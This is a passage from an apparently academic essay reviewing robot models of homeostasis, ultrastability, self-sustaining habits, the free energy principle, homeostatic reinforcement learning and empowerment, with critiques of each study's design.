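*τᵢ* d*yᵢ*/d*t* = −*yᵢ* + Σⱼ *wⱼᵢzⱼ* + *Iᵢ*, where *zⱼ* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*yⱼ* + *bⱼ*)))

Here *yᵢ* is the neuron's internal activation and *Iᵢ* is any sensor input. The time constant *τᵢ* determines how slowly the activation changes. Each *wⱼᵢ* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The firing rate *zⱼ* lies between 0 and 1, and the bias *bⱼ* determines how much activation neuron *j* needs before it fires strongly. If nothing reaches a neuron, the term −*yᵢ* returns its activation to zero.

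In many networks of this kind, the connection strengths stay fixed once evolution has chosen them. Di Paolo let them change during the robot's life, but only when the receiving neuron was firing too much or too little. Each connection had its own Hebbian learning rule, which changes a connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links. In a simple version, the change in *wⱼᵢ* is proportional to *pᵢzⱼzᵢ*. The factor *pᵢ* is zero while neuron *i* is firing within its range. Outside that range, it is positive or negative depending on whether the neuron is firing too much or too little. The neurons' activity plays the same role as the magnets' angles in the homeostat, but the connections change gradually, by an amount that depends on the activity, whereas the homeostat's jump to random values.

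Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select the networks and their learning rules. Robots scored points for approaching lamps and for keeping their neurons within range. According to Williams, Di Paolo then tested the evolved robots on several hundred more lamps and swapped the left and right sensors of those that stayed reliable.

A robot that had steered toward the brighter side now steered away from it. In most cases the failure also pushed neurons out of their ranges, and their connections began to change. After a long period of steering the wrong way, about half of the reliable robots approached lamps again. Some also recovered when Di Paolo changed the sensitivity of their sensors or the strength of their motors on one side.

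Recovery time increased roughly linearly with the robot's age at the swap. Ashby's homeostat would not behave like this, because its chance of finding a good setting does not depend on how long it has been stable. Something in the evolved networks must have kept accumulating during normal life, perhaps small changes made when a neuron briefly left its range.

No robot met swapped sensors during evolution, so selection had never favoured robots that could cope with them. This makes the result more informative than the one from Izquierdo and Harvey's forager, which evolution had selected for the ability to reverse an association. Williams criticises a 2004 simulation by Hoinville and Henaff on similar grounds. Their one-legged robot kept its speed under disturbances, but they tested it only on those it had already met during evolution.

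### Stable neurons and a robot that still fails

The robot can recover because its neurons' activity depends partly on what it does. Its sensors receive one pattern of light when it drives towards a lamp and another when it drives away. Evolution produced networks whose neurons stay within range under the first pattern. If the neurons leave their ranges under the second, the connections keep changing until the neurons return to range. In some networks, this happens only once the robot is approaching lamps again.

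Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, picture the neurons' ranges as a box. The permitted combinations of activity form a rectangle for two neurons, an ordinary box for three, and a box with more dimensions for larger networks. Connections change only while the network's state is outside the box. Iizuka and Di Paolo write that good behaviour will return "very likely, though not necessarily" once the state is back inside.

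Selection favoured robots that approached lamps while their neurons stayed within range. To recover after its sensors are swapped, a robot needs its neurons to stay within range *only* when it approaches lamps. A robot whose neurons would also stay within range while it drove in circles in the dark would have lost no fitness during evolution, because with normal sensors it never drove that way. After the swap, however, it might settle into circling in the dark, and nothing in the network would then cause any further change.

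Some of the recoveries may also have been easier than they look. A robot can reach a lamp with only one working sensor by moving in loops that drift toward the light. Di Paolo's robot steered smoothly with both sensors before they were swapped, but moved in such loops after it recovered. Williams doubts that the task is a good test, since a robot that no longer compares its left and right sensors doesn't need to adjust to the swap.

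Another researcher, Balaam, rebuilt the simulation and found that fewer robots recovered. He also found that almost 10 per cent of random, unevolved networks of the same size produced light-seeking. If every new arrangement of connections had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing light-seeking, seven arrangements would give a better than even chance of finding one that did. This is only a rough comparison because a real network changes gradually. The robot would also keep a good arrangement only if its neurons settled there. Still, a recovery rate of one half is less impressive when the behaviour is this common in random networks.

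Williams also objects to the learning rules. Hebbian changes tend to reinforce themselves, since a stronger connection makes its target neuron more active, which can strengthen the connection further. Weights may then reach the limits of their permitted range and leave neurons stuck fully on or off, the opposite of what the model requires. Neuroscientists call processes that counteract this tendency "homeostatic plasticity". In one such process, a neuron that has been too active for a long time weakens all its incoming connections together.

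Better learning rules or a harder task might remove these difficulties, but the connection between stable neurons and light-seeking would remain arbitrary. Di Paolo could have rewarded robots for fleeing lamps while keeping their neurons within the same ranges. If someone had then swapped their sensors, those robots would have rewired themselves until they fled again. The light does not sustain the neurons the way sugar sustains a bacterium. Di Paolo raised problems with the 2000 model in a 2003 paper and presented a simpler controller that worked more like Ashby's machine.

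### Making the link tighter

An obvious improvement would be to change what selection rewards. During evolution, an experimenter could stop some robots from reaching the lamps and deduct points if their neurons still stayed within range. This should produce fewer robots that settle while they fail, though the experimenter would still decide what counts as failure.

Iizuka and Di Paolo made the link more specific by giving the network two boxes and the robot two kinds of lamp, A and B. They used artificial evolution to tie each box to approaching one kind of lamp. They wanted to model a preference, meaning a choice that an agent sticks to despite disturbances but can eventually change. While the network's activity stayed in one box, its connections did not change, and the robot kept approaching one kind of lamp and ignoring the other. When something upset this stability, the connections changed,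 and the activity could move into the other box.

In many models of behaviour, a system stays in one stable pattern until noise pushes it into another. Iizuka and Di Paolo doubted that this counted as a change of preference, and they did not want their robot's preferences to depend on noise alone. Some of the robot's changes followed an external disturbance, and others arose from its own history of acting. At some times the lamps could influence its network, and at others they had little effect. Iizuka and Di Paolo concluded that neither the network nor the surroundings alone determined what the robot preferred.

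The title refers to Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. Iizuka and Di Paolo translate this into Ashby's terms. A system is in tension when its state causes its organisation to change, and satisfied when its organisation stays the same. They connect the idea to self-producing organisms, but what perseveres in their robot is a set of connection strengths. They acknowledge that, apart from symmetry, they placed the boxes arbitrarily. The model shows how a preference could last and change without a "motivation" module to store it, but it gives the robot no reason of its own to prefer one box to the other, or either box to the space outside.

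Another approach makes the robot depend less on recovery. In Di Paolo's *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, neurons fluctuate faster than the robot moves, and each neuron's average activity stays the same whatever input it receives. As Williams explains it, the bias *b* of each neuron changes according to

*τ_b* d*b*/d*t* = −(*b* + *y*)

The bias stops changing when *b* equals −*y*, where the firing rate is exactly one half. If the activation stays high, the bias falls until the rate comes back down. A neuron therefore cannot signal a bright light by firing strongly for as long as the light is there. The network has to steer by changing the pattern of its oscillations, which involves many neurons. When Di Paolo swapped, disabled or moved the sensors, such networks, with between 4 and 20 neurons, kept more of their light-seeking ability than ordinary ones. This robustness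 is useful, but it differs from ultrastability because the network loses less ability rather than searching for a new way to succeed.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to the experiments with distorted vision and asked whether a habit could be a self-sustaining pattern with its own identity. If so, a robot might have something to preserve besides a range an experimenter had assigned to its neurons.

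### From magnets to moving robots

Ashby imagined a homeostat that moved around and looked for well-lit places. Battle (2015) took up the idea in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. In simulation, the classic homeostat design could control a robot that had to stay within range of a single light. Battle then put it into a physical robot that could move in two directions and rotate. Two homeostat units were enough to control a simulated robot with two degrees of freedom, even with no direct connection between them. Each unit moved the robot, which changed what both units sensed, so they still affected each other through the environment.

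In this design, a mobile homeostat rewires itself when the light level goes outside set limits. If it settles in the dark, it is still outside those limits, so it avoids the problem with Di Paolo's robot, whose neurons can be stable while its behaviour fails. But it avoids this problem because its designer chose light level as the quantity to regulate, and the robot does not need light for anything else.

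Di Paolo remarked in slides from 2006 that there were not many ultrastable robots. Recent work on robots that adapt while running, or "online", mostly has a more practical goal. *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity* used Boolean networks, whose nodes are either on or off and update according to logical rules. The robots learned to move around without collisions by changing how their proximity sensors fed into the network, without changing the network itself. The title refers by analogy to phenotypic plasticity, in which organisms with the same genes develop differently in different environments. Changing only the sensor connections also leaves fewer possibilities to search, which helps with Ashby's problem of scale.

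Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, argues that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled places because they cannot handle unexpected situations. The thesis investigates what allows a robot to change its behaviour as it runs, with the aim of making robots more effective elsewhere. That is a good reason to build adaptive machines, but it requires a measure of how well the robot is doing its job, which the people who want the job done will usually supply. A robot that can use a model of its own body may need less trial and error after it is damaged, but the model does not determine what the robot should try to preserve.

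### What the limits protect

Ashby's relay closes at about 45 degrees because only a large swing produces enough current to work it. Swinging to 50 degrees does not damage the magnet. As Di Paolo points out in his 2006 slides, it is hard to see in what sense a variable is essential if it can leave its limits without killing the system.

One solution is to have the alarm go off some way before the lethal limit, as pain normally does. Ashby recognised that an ultrastable system might pursue the wrong goal, or act too late, if its triggers were in the wrong place. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had broken an arm without complaint, and her mother had several times smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. Her triggers were badly placed because a hot stove destroys skin whether or not it hurts. The homeostat has no lethal limit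 separate from its trigger, so a relay that closed at 30 degrees would have been no better or worse for the machine than one that closed at 60.

The homeostat is also not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, because its relay detects only that a magnet has gone too far, not which way it is moving. If a new setting is bringing the magnet back too slowly, the switch will step again and discard a setting that would have worked.

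When an ultrastable system rewires itself, its previous organisation disappears, which Williams calls "organisation death". A cell could not normally try out random changes to its chemistry, since most of them would kill it before it found one that worked. The homeostat can fail thousands of times because its magnets, coils and switches last through every failure. Failure does not threaten Di Paolo's robot either. If someone disabled its learning rules after the swap, it would drive away from every lamp, with its neurons outside their ranges, for as long as the simulation ran.

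## Can a habit, instead of a body, be what maintains itself?

A robot with a metabolism is hard to build, and in 2003 Di Paolo suggested giving robots habits instead. Habits, like cells, need upkeep. A pianist who stops practising slowly loses the neural connections and muscle control that made her playing fluent. Each practice session restores them and makes the next one easier. If what a habit depends on lasts only because someone keeps performing the habit, then the habit is precarious, and a pattern of behaviour is maintaining itself.

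### Sensorimotor autonomy

In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran turned the suggestion into a theory of agency. Its basic unit is the sensorimotor scheme, an organised way of coordinating movement with sensation, such as reaching for a cup. *Attention is all they need* (2024) explains that a scheme's supports can lie in the brain, the body or the surroundings. Schemes also support one another. An agent has sensorimotor autonomy when its schemes form an operationally closed and precarious network, which lasts only while the agent keeps performing the schemes.

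Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a scheme can help or harm the viability of this network, much as temperature can help or harm a cell. For example, a violinist's new grip may disrupt her bowing and posture without endangering her life. The network therefore has norms of its own, although in animals it depends on a living body. A robot might have such a network and such norms without a metabolism.

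Not everyone accepts this last step. Rafiee and Sutton interpret the enactive view as the claim that nothing is autonomous without a body that sustains and regulates itself. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) hoped robotics could capture self-maintenance at the level of behaviour, but left open whether an identity can exist at that level without physical self-construction.

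### A controller that wears paths

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) compare a habit to a footpath. Walkers flatten the grass, which makes later walkers more likely to go the same way, and if people stop coming, the grass grows back. Their controller for a simulated robot works on the same principle. It treats the robot's current sensor readings and motor settings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a point in a space with one dimension for each sensor and each motor.

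As the robot behaves, the point moves, and the controller leaves markers called nodes along its path. Each node stores a position, the velocity at which the sensors and motors were changing there, and a weight *w* that starts at zero. The controller adds nodes only where existing ones are sparse or faint. Each weight then changes according to

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*, where *d* = 2/(1 + exp(1000*r*²))

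and *r* is the distance between the node and the robot's present state. The −1 makes every node fade steadily. When the robot is exactly at the node, *d* is 1 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. The two terms balance at a distance of about 0.054, so a node gains weight only when the robot comes back to almost the same state. A node that the robot does not revisit for 1,000 time units has about 15 per cent of its original strength.

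Each node steers the robot in two ways: it makes the motors change as they were changing when the controller created the node, and it pulls the robot's state toward the node's position. The controller averages these influences, and nodes that are close to the robot's current state and heavily weighted count most. It controls only the motors, so what the sensors register next depends on the robot's body and surroundings. New nodes have no influence for their first 10 time units, because otherwise the robot would mostly repeat what it had just done. The controller doesn't reward any behaviour.

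### The habits that formed

In the simplest experiment, the robot could move only forward and backward along a line with a light on it. Egbert and Barandiaran drove it back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units, then handed control to the nodes. The robot kept oscillating at about the same speed, amplitude and distance from the light. At time 35 they moved it back to its starting place, which put it in an unfamiliar combination of light level and motor speed, and it soon resumed the oscillation.

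They then took a two-wheeled robot with two light sensors and trained it for 100 time units either to drive straight to a light, to wiggle toward it, or to avoid it. Every 50 time units they moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random settings. The robot kept up its trained behaviour for longer than its nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement, so the behaviour was renewing the nodes that produced it.

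In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They filled its controller with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, then repeatedly released the robot from random starting states. It fell into a few repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light. All five kept the robot within a fixed range of distances from the light, although some other randomly initialised robots had habits that kept them away from it. Because no one chose these patterns, they are better candidates for the robot's own norms than the neuron ranges that Di Paolo assigned to his light-seeking robots.

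Egbert and Barandiaran reason that a habit would disappear if something prevented the robot from performing it, because its nodes would fade. Their experiments moved the robot but did not test this. By their equations, fading alone would not erase a habit, because the controller takes an average and only the relative strength of nearby nodes matters. If all the nodes around a state have faded equally, they steer the robot much as they did when fresh. An old habit is lost only when newer or better-used nodes nearby outweigh it. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), which uses the same kind of controller, one robot drove in loops with squarish corners for several hundred time units, then briefly returned to the same nodes three times near the end of the run.

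Di Paolo and Thompson's objection to programmed energy loss applies here too, since a node with negligible strength is still in memory, where anyone could restore it. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that the model contains no thermodynamics and claim only that its habits are dissipative in a mathematical sense. A robot whose connections physically deteriorated with disuse would come closer to what the theory requires.

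### The free energy principle

The footpath model is one mechanism for forming habits, not a general description of agents that have them. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, look for such a description in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a small share of the states it could be in. A fish, for instance, is nearly always in water. If a sensory state *s* has probability *p*(*s*) for a given kind of organism, its "surprise" is −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when *s* is improbable and has nothing to do with feeling surprised. An organism cannot calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of *s*. It can in principle calculate its free energy,

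*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

where *D* measures how far the organism's implicit estimate of the causes is from the best estimate that *s* allows. Since *D* is never negative, surprise can never exceed *F*, and an organism that keeps *F* low stays in states that are normal for it. It can do this by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by acting to bring about more probable sensations, which is called active inference. Eating when hungry is an example of the latter.

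Two pendulums that hang from the same beam and fall into step also fit this description. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore single out systems that choose actions by the free energy they expect to result. Such a system favours actions that should lead to sensations it prefers or teach it about its surroundings. Their example is a bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues simulated in 2020. It swam forward when it expected the concentration of food to rise, and tumbled into a new direction when swimming on looked less worthwhile. Kiverstein and colleagues regard this as minimal adaptivity, because the bacterium can track how well it is doing through changes in free energy. But its preference for rising concentrations was built into the model, and the simulated bacterium would have persisted without food.

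Several enactivists consider the principle unsuitable for describing agents at all. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object that it describes systems that keep returning to the same set of states, so their past has no lasting effect on them. An organism's history changes what it can do, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or a person learns a skill. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system that balances exploration against exploitation must keep forming and dissolving temporary patterns without settling into any, so its path depends on its history. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

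Aguilera and colleagues object to the free energy principle on mathematical grounds. They studied simple linear systems subject to noise and found that the principle's equations hold only if the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Enactivists think agency requires an asymmetry, since an agent adjusts its relation to its surroundings and the surroundings do not do the same. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that scientific models are idealisations, and that a real agent may break the assumption for a while but conform to it on average. This is a fair defence of the principle as an approximation, but it is less helpful for their own purpose, because a model that averages out the asymmetry omits what was supposed to distinguish an agent from a pendulum.

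A third dispute concerns boundaries. The principle separates a system from its environment by a "Markov blanket", a set of variables that carries all the statistical influence between the two. Kathryn Nave points out that a modeller has to know how an organism is organised before drawing the blanket, and Raja and colleagues add that a blanket, unlike a cell's membrane, is not made by what it encloses. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest giving each process in a closed network its own blanket. Process A would then enable process B if A's activity kept B in the states B needs. This is a promising but so far informal translation of operational closure.

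### How a habit could fail

If a goal is simply a state in which a system tends to settle, the system cannot fail, because wherever it ends up was its goal. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that, on this definition, the goal of every living thing would be to die.

Adding a component that sets goals does not help either. Di Paolo and Iizuka showed this with a simulated agent that caught falling circles and avoided diamonds, or did the reverse, depending on an external signal. When they replaced the signal with a small oscillating circuit influenced by the agent's own sensors, the agent appeared to choose its own targets. But the circuit could have done the same thing from another room, controlling the agent remotely.

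Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary constraint on many schemes at once. A guest at a party who wants ginger ale may look in the fridge, try the pantry and then walk to a shop. The goal is whatever holds these schemes together until the guest has the drink or gives up. Schemes also presuppose one another. Opening the hand to grasp the fridge door presupposes that the arm has reached it. Barandiaran and Rama treat an error as a failure of coordination between schemes, or between schemes and the goal they serve.

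Their main example is a mistake that babies of about 8 to 12 months make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B in full view, but after a few seconds' delay the baby reaches for A. The habit of reaching for A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. Babies make the mistake much less often when researchers test only where the babies look, or let them stand instead of sit for the B trials. This suggests that the mistake involves how babies coordinate looking, posture and reaching, and is not just a false belief about where the toy is.

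A single habit can fail more simply, by destroying the conditions for its own repetition. One of Egbert and Barandiaran's robots turned in tight loops that each brought it slightly closer to the light, until it reached states where other nodes took over and the looping stopped. The habit failed to maintain itself, and it was not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense because nothing in the robot detected or counteracted the drift.

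### Compulsions and the question of whose stake it is

When the looping stopped, the robot's motors, sensors and controller still worked as before, and it did something else. *Bringing Forth Within* describes the identity that emerges in a habit as concerned with its own maintenance, and in this case only the habit was at stake. Egbert and Barandiaran allow that a habit can harm its "host", and they leave open whether one habit is enough for agency. Barandiaran and Rama think it is not. They write that a lone habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject", and that a subject exists only when many habits depend on one another.

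If the agent is the web of habits, anything that threatens the web also threatens the agent. But Egbert and Barandiaran's robot does not have such a web. One of its habits can keep another from forming, since a robot that always avoids light never enters the states in which light-seeking could develop. However, they did not show that its habits depended on one another to last, or that the robot did anything to preserve the set.

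A habit can sustain itself without being goal-directed, as compulsions show. Smoking may kill the smoker, but it sustains itself through repetition, so it meets the standard for a self-sustaining habit at least as well as a harmless routine does. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that goal-directed action normally brings itself to an end, through success, frustration or abandonment, and they call robots that hover around their targets indefinitely almost pathological. For Barandiaran and Rama, someone who keeps checking a door that she knows is locked is not pursuing a goal. By these criteria, the behaviour of a robot that circles a light forever is closer to a compulsion than to goal-directed action.

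Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, argue that bad habits are puzzling only if one considers each habit in isolation. A habit can maintain itself and still be bad for a person if it conflicts with the rest of her network of habits. This account works well for a smoker whose cough is ruining her singing, but less well for a drinker whose friendships, evenings and job all revolve around the pub, because giving up drinking would threaten most of his other habits. Judged only by whether the network persists, drinking is good for him, so any case against it has to rest on the harm to his body, such as liver damage.

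## Would a robot that can be damaged have needs of its own?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving a robot a soft, sensor-filled body that, like living tissue, is vulnerable to damage. Engineers usually try to build robots that tolerate almost anything. The proposed robot would represent its own internal condition, and its motives would come from keeping that condition within safe limits.

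### A body that registers harm

Man and Damasio object that many definitions of intelligence refer to the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overriding goal of preserving itself, as organisms do through homeostasis. On their account, feelings are how the body's state appears in the mind, and they help regulate behaviour. A machine with some equivalent of feelings could judge its actions by how they affected its own condition.

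SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes researchers who complain that today's robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. An ordinary battery gauge would not be enough for this. The researchers are more cautious about the machines they propose, which they say would show "equivalents to feeling", work better across a range of environments, and provide a way to study consciousness.

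A hard robot can also be fragile, as one made of glass would be, and softness alone does not give a robot needs. But a soft body can be damaged gradually, so a sensor can register the damage as it develops. A steel arm that hits a table is usually either unharmed or broken. A soft skin stretches first, and strain sensors spread through it detect both the shape of the table edge and the load on the skin. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) lists this use of the body's surface to sense the world and oneself at once among the necessary features of an organism's concern for itself.

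Man and Damasio propose using deep learning to combine a robot's senses, much as a network can learn to match lip movements with speech sounds. A robot might learn to connect the look of a sharp edge with a tear in its skin. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, they write that they suspect the robot's basic goals and values "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed."

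Other engineers had already built some of the parts, including electronic skins that detect and locate damage, an arm modelled on an octopus's, and self-healing materials. Man and Damasio's article is a proposal, and they did not assemble these parts into a robot. The experiment that followed three years later used a program with no body.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Regulation can give an agent a motive if the agent learns from reward and the reward depends on its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how this might happen in animals. They describe an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood glucose. The animal's drive is the distance from that point to the set point, which is the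 ideal state. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

Suppose a robot regulates only one quantity, its energy, which has a set point of 1.0. Its drive is the square of the distance between its energy level and the set point, and each meal adds 0.2 to its energy.

| Meal | Energy | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.16 → 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.04 → 0 | 0.04 |
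| Third | 1.0 → 1.2 | 0 → 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fourth | 1.2 → 1.4 | 0.04 → 0.16 | −0.12 |

The same meal gives the hungrier robot three times as much reward, and after the second meal, eating another becomes a punishment. With a conventional reward of +1 per meal, the robot would keep eating forever.

Animals sometimes overeat. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates a food's benefit from its taste and texture, and that a wrong estimate can keep it eating past its set point. A robot would face a similar problem, because its reward would depend on its sensors. If it could tamper with its energy gauge to hold the reading at 1.0, its reward would give it no reason to eat.

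With several quantities, Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

*D* = (Σᵢ |*cᵢ* − *hᵢ*|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

where *hᵢ* is the current value of quantity *i*, *cᵢ* is its set point, and *n* is larger than *m*, which is larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the formula gives the drives in the table when energy is the only quantity. But if the robot is also 0.4 short of water, its first meal reduces the drive from about 0.226 to 0.165, and the reward falls from 0.12 to about 0.06. A thirsty animal does indeed value food less.

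They also proved that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the agent discounts later rewards. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start, *D*₁ the drive after one step and so on, the rewards are *D*₀ − *D*₁, *D*₁ − *D*₂ and so on. Discounting them by *γ* and collecting terms gives

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + … = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *D*₀, so it maximizes its reward by minimizing the sum in the second bracket, its discounted future deviations. Without discounting, gains and losses would cancel out, so a robot that nearly ran out of energy at noon and recovered by evening would get as much reward as one that had kept a good supply all day.

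### Simulated bodies

Keramati and Gutkin's simulations involved simple choices. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and colleagues applied the same kind of reward to agents that had to control their movements continuously. They trained the agents with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. According to Yoshida (2025), each agent receives signals about its surroundings, its body's posture and movement, and its internal state, but its reward depends only on the internal state. It gets no reward for moving well, and reaching food is rewarded only through the food's effect on that state.

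The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal condition. In an earlier version of the work, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida and colleagues (2021) compared several rewards from previous studies and found that the reduction in drive performed best. An alternative is to penalise the agent at each step for its distance from the set point. By the equation above, that penalty would favour the same behaviour in the long run, so any advantage of the drive reduction must be that an agent can learn from it more easily.

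The agents' skill at moving serves to regulate their internal state, as Man and Damasio wanted. But they seek food only because of the reward, since the program could keep running with their simulated energy at zero.

### A classifier that feeds on digits

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google tried to put a network's learning machinery at risk, so that its mistakes would impair its ability to think. They criticised earlier "homeostatic" systems, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, for keeping arbitrary values in range while their actions had no consequences for their own operation.

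Their network classifies images of handwritten digits. Its vulnerable quantity is its learning rate, which determines how much each error changes its connections. A network with a low rate adapts too slowly when the world changes, and one with a high rate is easily disrupted by the latest examples. After every 100 images, the network may "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. To decide, the network trains one simulated copy of itself at the altered rate and another at the present rate, both on the last 100 images, and ingests the digit only if the altered copy classifies those images better.

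Man and colleagues then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. If zero and nine change places, an image that used to lower the learning rate now raises it. They compared their homeostatic network with one whose learning rate was constant and another whose rate wandered at random, running each 20 times. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. With up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the homeostatic network was only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network raised its learning rate in unstable periods but was slow to lower it afterwards. Results were similar on a set of clothing images.

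The network clearly adapts to change, but the comparison doesn't show that vulnerability is the reason. The study lacked a third control: a network that ingested no digits but tested higher and lower learning rates on recent images and adopted whichever worked. Such a network might have done as well or better. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate, as they acknowledge.

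The design also involves less risk than their description suggests. They write that misidentifying a digit can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true one. If the network mistakes a nine for a zero, its learning rate falls just as it would for a zero. Unlike a person who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, the network always gets the effect it expected and has already tested on a copy of itself.

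### Acting before the need arises

Correcting a deviation after it happens is a poor strategy for a body that is easily damaged, because some damage is permanent. Animals often act before the deviation occurs. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

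Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing. Warming up first reduced the total deviation once the alcohol arrived, so the agent learned to do it. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes simulated foragers that planned ahead when resources were sparse, for example by stocking up. In both cases, the foresight came from minimising deviations over time, without a separate rule for anticipating needs.

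Allostasis is the physiologists' term for regulation in advance of need. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling introduced the idea as a possible replacement for homeostasis. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) explains his view that the brain predicts what the body will need and may override the signals that would pull it back to a fixed ideal. The result is "stability through change". On this view, a rise in blood pressure before a sprint is not an error for the body to correct. Keramati and Gutkin keep a fixed set point and let the agent learn to protect it. They argue that their theory, unlike allostasis as they understand it, predicts that animals can learn deliberate precautions as well as reflexes. One such precaution is pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

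The *Interoceptive machine framework*, a 2026 proposal by the neuroscientist Diego Candia-Rivera, combines homeostasis and allostasis with a third principle that it calls enactive, by which an agent acts to generate the data it needs. It distinguishes a reading that merely reports on a machine from one that alters what the machine does. In one version, an agent's reward at each step is

*r* = *r*_task − *λc*

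where *r*_task rewards the assigned job, *c* measures how far internal variables such as energy or motor strain are outside their preferred ranges, and *λ* sets how much this matters. The agent's internal state can also change how it chooses. When the agent is in poor condition, a cautious version sticks more closely to actions it already expects to work, whereas a searching version tries more alternatives.

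Candia-Rivera suggests that this arrangement may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. Subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee this by itself. If the penalty *λc* is 5 and the task reward is 10, the agent still has a net score of 5 after wearing itself out. To guarantee it, the designer would have to let the penalty grow without limit or forbid the dangerous states.

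The framework also sets four measurable requirements. An agent must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds when something disturbs it, adjust its learning or decisions to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its state deviates. These are useful engineering tests, though Candia-Rivera denies that artificial systems have any existential concern.

### Keeping one's options open

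Another proposed drive, empowerment, needs no set point. An empowered agent can do many different things that make a difference it can perceive. If *A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is what its sensors register next, its empowerment in state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the two, the number of bits that one gives about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay put or move in four directions, and can sense where it is. In the open it can bring about five results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three results and about 1.6 bits. If the robot is bolted to the floor, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. It would also be zero if the robot could move freely but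 sensed nothing.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge assess this drive against Froese and Ziemke's two requirements. They propose that zero empowerment marks the limit of an agent's viability, because an agent that can no longer affect anything it perceives cannot restore itself. Switching a robot off always reduces its empowerment to zero, even when its battery is full. A robot that maintains its empowerment keeps the capacity to go on maintaining it. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that this circularity amounts to organisational closure, and they even call such agents autopoietic.

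That is too generous, because a robot that avoids corners does nothing to sustain its motors. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximising empowerment will not make an agent's existence precarious, and that they have not shown how an agent would establish its own boundary. They claim only that empowerment could help maintain a precarious existence that something else had brought about.

Guckelsberger and Salge's case for adaptivity is better. Adaptivity requires an agent to tell whether it is nearing the limits of its viability. They imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a wind. It may be intact until it falls, but if it can look ahead, it can tell that the middle of the bridge is safer than the edge. Some situations can therefore be worse than others for an agent that is still undamaged. In an earlier simulation, Guckelsberger and Polani found that agents maximising empowerment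 could survive even when energy was scarce.

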